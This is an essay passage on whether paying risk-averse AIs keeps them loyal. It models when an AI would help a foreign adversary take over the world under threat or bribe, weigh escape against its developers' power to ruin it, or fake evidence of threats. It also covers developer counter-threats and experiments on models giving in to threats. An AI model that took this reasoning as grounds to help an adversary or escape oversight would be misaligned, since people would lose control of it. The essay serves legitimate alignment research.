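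This is a strong argument against bribery, but a threat works on the 99.3% that the AI already has.

### Dai's two threats

Dai described two threats, for AIs with different goals. In the first, the AI values resources for their own sake, and its worst outcome is to have none. It receives a message that seems to come from a foreign adversary, telling it to help the adversary secretly take over the world. If the adversary judges that the AI isn't making every effort, they will destroy its data centres and leave it with nothing. If the adversary wins, they will protect the AI and keep it supplied forever.

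The second case uses the paperclip AI from earlier, which likes blue paperclips, dislikes red ones and has no floor on its utility. The adversary threatens to launch red paperclips into space and then destroy the Earth, so that nobody can make blue ones again. If the AI helps and the adversary wins, the adversary will keep the universe free of paperclips of either colour.

Dai thought the AI would concede in both cases, because this seemed the best way to avoid a catastrophe. Neither AI cares who rules the world, so helping the adversary is not in itself bad for it. It has a reason to refuse only if the developers make helping dangerous.

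### When either side can ruin the AI

Thornley replies to the first case that the developers can also threaten to leave the AI with nothing, and more credibly. They can watch it closely and cut off its pay, and they have a record of keeping their commitments. The adversary probably can't see what the AI is doing, so they might strike an AI that obeyed or spare one that didn't. They would also have to destroy data centres, which is harder than stopping the AI's pay.

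Suppose the adversary would strike 5% of the time if the AI refused and 1% if it obeyed, and the developers would wrongly cut off a loyal AI 1% of the time. Refusing then carries about a 6% chance of ruin. If the developers would catch and punish a disloyal AI 30% of the time, obeying carries a 31% chance of ruin, so the AI refuses. If they would do so only 3% of the time, obeying carries a 4% chance, so the AI obeys.

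Risk aversion makes no difference to these choices because, as with the agent managing Bob's money, both parties threaten to take everything. So the AI picks the option with the smaller chance of losing everything.

Risk aversion does help the AI resist the promise in the adversary's message. Suppose the adversary has a 10% chance of winning and offers the AI $1 million if they do. A linear AI with $500 would help even at a 90% risk that the developers would catch it, because the offer would still be worth $10,000 on average. The CARA agent would place little value on the $1 million. In Dai's first case, then, a satiable AI resists the threat about as well as a linear one and resists the promise much better.

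The developers can also send the AI fake threats and punish it for obeying them. Suppose the AI can't tell fake threats from real ones, and the developers would never catch it helping a real adversary. If a real adversary would carry out its threat 5% of the time after a refusal and never after obedience, the AI should refuse once more than about 5% of the threats are fake. If the adversary would always carry out its threat after a refusal, the AI should refuse only if more than half of the threats are fake.

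### A model with two ratios

The second case is harder, because the AI's utility has no floor and the developers' main punishment is to stop paying it. Thornley relies on the AI's ability to mitigate a catastrophe by spending its pay in ways that make up for part of the harm. The paperclip AI would do this by making blue paperclips.

In his model, the worst outcome requires both that the adversary carries out the threat and that mitigation fails. The AI's choice affects both chances, and two ratios describe its effect:

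adversary's ratio = chance of the threat being carried out if the AI refuses / chance if it concedes

developers' ratio = chance of mitigation failing if the AI concedes / chance if it refuses

The AI concedes if conceding lowers the chance that the adversary carries out the threat by a larger factor than it raises the chance that mitigation fails. Suppose the adversary would carry out the threat 2% of the time after a refusal and 0.5% of the time after a concession, so conceding lowers that chance by a factor of four. If the AI refuses, it keeps its salary, and mitigation fails 10% of the time. If it concedes, the developers usually find out and stop paying, so mitigation fails 90% of the time, which is nine times as often. The AI therefore refuses.

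| AI's choice | Threat carried out | Mitigation fails | Both happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Concedes | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45% |

The AI therefore refuses. It would concede if the developers were worse at noticing disloyalty, so that mitigation failed only 30% of the time after a concession, because conceding would then carry a 0.15% chance of the worst outcome.

Neither ratio includes what the AI would lose by meeting the demand, because the harm is so great that the critical risk is close to zero whatever the demand is. Even if betraying its developers lost the AI a full unit of utility, as much as all the blue paperclips in the world are worth to it, this would matter only if conceding reduced the chance of 2,000 red paperclips by less than one in 485 million.

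The first part of the argument that satiable agents are easy victims therefore still holds in Thornley's model. The AI loses almost nothing by meeting the demand, and is protected because meeting it might be more dangerous than refusing. A floor on utility would let the AI's scruples matter more. An AI that valued only its $500, with zero as the worst outcome, and disliked betrayal by 0.1 units would concede only if doing so reduced its chance of ruin by more than about 10 percentage points.

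The model also assumes that mitigation either fails or removes all the harm, but in the earlier example, 394 blue paperclips still left about 2% of the harm from 2,000 red ones. The remaining harm limits the developers' ratio to about 51, even if mitigation always works after a refusal and never after a concession. If the AI could make 800 blue paperclips, the limit would be about 3,000. An adversary certain to spare an AI that obeyed would have an infinite ratio, so the developers' defence depends on the adversary being somewhat unreliable.

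### Harm that nobody can repair

Dai replied that the developers' ratio is about one in the paperclip case. If the adversary launches a million red paperclips and then triggers a nuclear war, mitigation will probably fail whether or not the AI stayed loyal. The adversary therefore needs a ratio only slightly above one. The threat can still work if the adversary is very unlikely to carry it out, as long as the adversary is even less likely to do so when the AI gives in.

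Suppose the chance that the threat is carried out is 1 in a million after a refusal and 0.99 in a million after a concession. If the threat is to make 2,000 red paperclips, this reduction of one in 100 million is worth almost five units of utility to the CARA agent, about five times as much as all possible blue paperclips. It would concede even if it were sure to lose its salary. A linear AI with the same tastes would compare a salary worth 500 blue paperclips with an expected reduction of 0.00002 red ones, and would refuse.

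This case therefore supports the claim that satiable agents concede more readily, but only for an agent whose utility falls without limit. A guarantor doesn't help if money can't make up for the loss, as in the earlier example of the dog.

One possible answer is that the AI could reduce the harm in advance. In a discussion with another critic about AI-caused catastrophes, Thornley argued that an AI can usually "bank" its payments by using them in ways that a later catastrophe can't undo. For example, an AI that cares how many paperclips anyone ever makes can make some now, and one that cares how many exist in the year 3000 can launch some into space.

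But what the AI has already secured doesn't affect its choice. For a CARA agent, 400 blue paperclips that are already safe reduce the harm from the threat by the same factor whether it refuses or concedes, so the ratios stay the same. Only what it could still secure by refusing can make refusal more attractive. The developers therefore have to pay the AI after the threat arrives, and soon enough for it to use the money before the adversary acts.

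### Rewards for reporting threats

Thornley suggested that developers promise extra pay to any AI that produces credible evidence of a threat. Suppose each extra dollar becomes one blue paperclip that survives whatever the adversary does, and nothing else affects the developers' ratio. A reward of y dollars then divides the harm by e^(0.01y), so the AI should refuse if that factor is larger than the adversary's ratio.

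| Adversary's ratio | Reward needed if the AI is sure to get it | Lowest chance of payment at which any reward would work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | $1 | 1% |
| 4 | $139 | 75% |
| 100 | $461 | 99% |

If the AI can bank the reward, a very small payment is enough to defeat an adversary whose ratio is slightly above one. An adversary who clearly distinguishes between AIs that obey and AIs that refuse is much harder to defeat, because the AI must be almost certain that the reward will arrive in time. *Risk-Averse AIs* reaches a similar conclusion about instructions that increase the risk of a catastrophe. According to the paper, an AI would tolerate a roughly tenfold increase if it were more than 90% sure that it would get and spend its pay even if the catastrophe happened. To tolerate a 1,000-fold increase, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure.

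So the disagreement is partly about what the AI values. If the adversary can destroy everything the AI could bank, or stop it from banking anything in time, the reward is worthless and Dai's objection stands. Rewards would also give an AI a reason to fake evidence of threats, if it could.

Thornley added that an adversary has to know what an AI values to make this kind of threat, and that developers might be able to keep this secret. Secrecy would help against outsiders, but the developers may not know what the AI values either, because the proposal is meant for AIs whose goals turned out differently from what their developers intended.

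### Tests and small counter-threats

Fake threats work less well in the paperclip case than in the first. If 99 of every 100 messages are tests, the AI has less reason to believe any one of them, but the chance that the threat is carried out falls by the same factor whether the AI refuses or concedes, so the adversary's ratio doesn't change. The AI would lose its salary if it failed a test, but the salary is worth very little compared with the harm from red paperclips.

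Thornley therefore considered having the developers make their own threats, such as creating a small number of red paperclips if they caught the AI working for an adversary. For a CARA agent, adding 100 red paperclips to any large number of them multiplies the harm by about 2.7. Suppose the developers would catch a disloyal AI 30% of the time and would never punish a loyal one. To outweigh an adversary's ratio of four, they would need to threaten only about 240 red paperclips, however many the adversary threatened. They would also need to be able to carry out this threat before the adversary destroyed the Earth.

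The other suggestion was to create red paperclips with a tiny probability whenever the AI failed a test. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 messages are tests, and a real adversary has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying out the threat if the AI refuses and a one in 20,000 chance if it concedes. The developers would have to punish only about one failed test in 20 million. However, they would need to make about as many red paperclips as the adversary threatened to, because 2,000 red paperclips are 22,000 times as bad as 1,000 to this AI.

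Dai had already said that presumably no developer would find it acceptable to match the adversary's threat to destroy the world. Thornley was unsure whether even the smaller threats would be acceptable, but he thought they were at least less bad, because the harm would be small or very unlikely. He also thought they might not be needed.

Red paperclips stand for whatever an AI most wants to prevent. For an AI that cared only about human welfare, the equivalent threat would be to make people suffer. *Risk-Averse AIs* advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation, partly because such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. The paper favours AIs that follow instructions within limits and would see some particularly serious disobedience as a catastrophe. Helping an adversary take over the world would then be a catastrophe in itself, so the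 AI would have a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on its pay. An adversary might still threaten to retrain it to disobey even more seriously.

### The developers as threateners

Thornley's reply to the first threat led Dai to a broader objection. If the developers can make the AI refuse by threatening to take everything it has, this threat probably does more than the pay to keep it loyal. For a CARA agent with $800, losing everything would be about 4,700 times as bad as getting another $100 would be good. So the proposal works only if the AI readily concedes to threats from its developers.

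Dai argued that the developers would then be a constant danger to the AI, because a mistake or a change in politics might one day leave it with nothing. Over enough time, that danger could exceed the one-off risk of trying to escape. Dai compared the AI to a scientist who works for nominal pay because an employer has seized an object of great sentimental value and threatens to destroy it.

Thornley answered that the AI would behave as though it cared only about the near future. At any moment it badly wants about $400 more than it has, and hardly cares about anything beyond that. If it earns $10 a day, it will have another $400 in 40 days. If there is a 1% chance each year that the developers ruin it, the risk is only about 0.1% over those 40 days, although it is about 40% over 50 years. An escape attempt might fail immediately and cost it the next $400. Thornley's own comparison was with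 an employee who earns more than $1 billion a year and will lose the job if caught undermining the employer.

This answer works best if the AI spends its pay as it earns it, in ways that nobody can undo. If the AI wants to keep its resources, as in Dai's first case, the developers could take its savings as well as its future pay. For a CARA agent, losing $400 is about 55 times as bad as gaining $400 is good. An AI with savings would therefore have more reason to look for a safer place to keep them, even if the risk of losing them in any one month were small.

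Dai also questioned whether an AI that faces adversaries would stay satiable. If the only way to prevent a universe full of red paperclips is to win a war, money is almost worthless to the AI until it has nearly enough to win, and then becomes extremely valuable. Thornley agreed that this would follow if the AI had no other way to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but thought it unlikely that the AI would have no other way. Even a fairly small chance that money could help in other ways would make the AI risk-averse again.

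### Winning over a cheaply satisfied AI

An AI whose unintended wants are easy to satisfy, such as one that mainly wants high scores, is also easy for adversaries to win over. In an essay for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen proposes that developers satisfy those wants before adversaries do, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously.

The essay suggests an experiment to find out how much reward this takes. The developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of the easily provided thing it wants most. They raise the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent, then give it that much throughout its deployment. Nobody could then improve the AI's position by more than about 1%.

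This protects the AI well against bribes. The next table shows how much protection a CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets from different amounts of money. The last column assumes that the developers take everything if they discover the bribe.

| AI's wealth | Most that a bribe can add to its utility | Most that a total loss can take away | Highest chance of discovery at which it would accept an unlimited bribe |
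| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 90% |
| $100 | 0.368 | 0.632 | 37% |
| $500 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

Satiating the AI neither weakens nor strengthens a threat to destroy everything it has, because it increases what the adversary and the developers can each take by the same amount. Suppose an adversary has a 5% chance of destroying everything the AI has if it refuses, and no chance if it obeys. The AI will obey if the developers have less than a 5% chance of catching it, whether it has $10 or $500. Mallen's argument therefore should not count as an answer to Dai's.

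The protection against bribes also depends on trust and on what else the AI wants. If the AI thinks the developers are 90% likely to give it the promised reward, an outsider it considers 95% likely to deliver can still bribe it. The essay also gives the example of an AI whose wants are 90% easily satisfied and 10% ambitious. Once the easily satisfied wants are met, the ambitious ones guide most of its choices, so an adversary could appeal to those instead.

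Mallen also criticized the Forethought proposal, arguing that risk-averse AIs would be easy to manipulate and that adversaries seemed to have the advantage. Thornley replied that risk aversion makes manipulation by promises harder, because beyond about $500 only the credibility of an offer matters. An AI that wasn't risk-averse might follow someone it hardly trusted if the promise were big enough. Both claims can be true, since an AI that is hard to sway with large promises can still be easy to sway with a small risk of losing what it has.

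Another critic pointed out that this also affects the AI's ordinary work. Suppose it has $500 and could earn a bonus later by giving honest advice on a safety problem. It would give worse advice if it thought honest advice carried even a 1% risk of losing the $500. Thornley agreed, and suggested promising to pay the $500 almost whatever the AI advised. The developers could also pay less than $500 to leave more room for the bonus. An AI with a guaranteed $100 would still prefer keeping it to attempting a rebellion with a 63% chance of success. But as the table shows, it would also accept an unlimited bribe if the chance of discovery were 37% or less.

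### What researchers have measured

There is some evidence that developers can make language models risk-averse. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports that Betley and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o using only 32 training examples, and that the model then described itself as risk-averse. The proposal also requires that models that learned caution from small gambles stay cautious when the stakes are enormous. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, they found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes with several training methods.

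This is encouraging for the plan to pay AIs not to rebel, but it doesn't show how they would respond to threats. The choices that the paper suggests for training, such as between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10, concern gains. A model could make all of these choices correctly whether or not its utility has a floor, but Dai's second threat depends on how that utility behaves far below zero.

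Oesterheld and colleagues tested models' responses to threats directly, although their aim was to test surrogate goals. In one of their 101 scenarios, a company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's online directory. In the surrogate version, ScamCo threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to estimate how often it would give in.

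In early trials, some models seemed never to give in. This would have made the main test trivial, so the researchers lengthened the prompt until the responses varied. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats (such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that pointless threats are rare in the text that models learn from, where people who make a threat usually have some reason to think the target will mind. They added instructions not to give in to pointless threats.

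How often these models gave in therefore depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A model that gives in when threatened with pizza isn't comparing what it would lose by giving in with the harm of punishment, so the concept of critical risk may not describe it well. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and newer models may respond more consistently.

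The results on surrogate goals are more informative because they compare each model's response to the substitute threat with its own response to the original. The three-step method uses a fresh context because a model might give in less often if its context showed that the threat was harmless to the user. This method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn without a threat, for instance in a bush fire, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models.

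A surrogate goal could make some threats against a risk-averse AI less harmful, but the AI would still be just as likely to help the adversary, which is what worried Dai.

Mallen tried a version of the satiation experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly took the donation in one trial and refused to choose in the other. Neither trial involved threats.

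None of these researchers both varied how satiable a model was and measured how often it conceded. Combining the two kinds of experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could train copies of a model to different levels of risk aversion, give them different amounts of money, and threaten them all in the same way, varying the chance of punishment. If a model had learned CARA preferences, its wealth should not affect the chance of punishment at which it starts paying when the threatened loss is a fixed sum. When the threat is to take everything, that chance should fall steeply as wealth rises.
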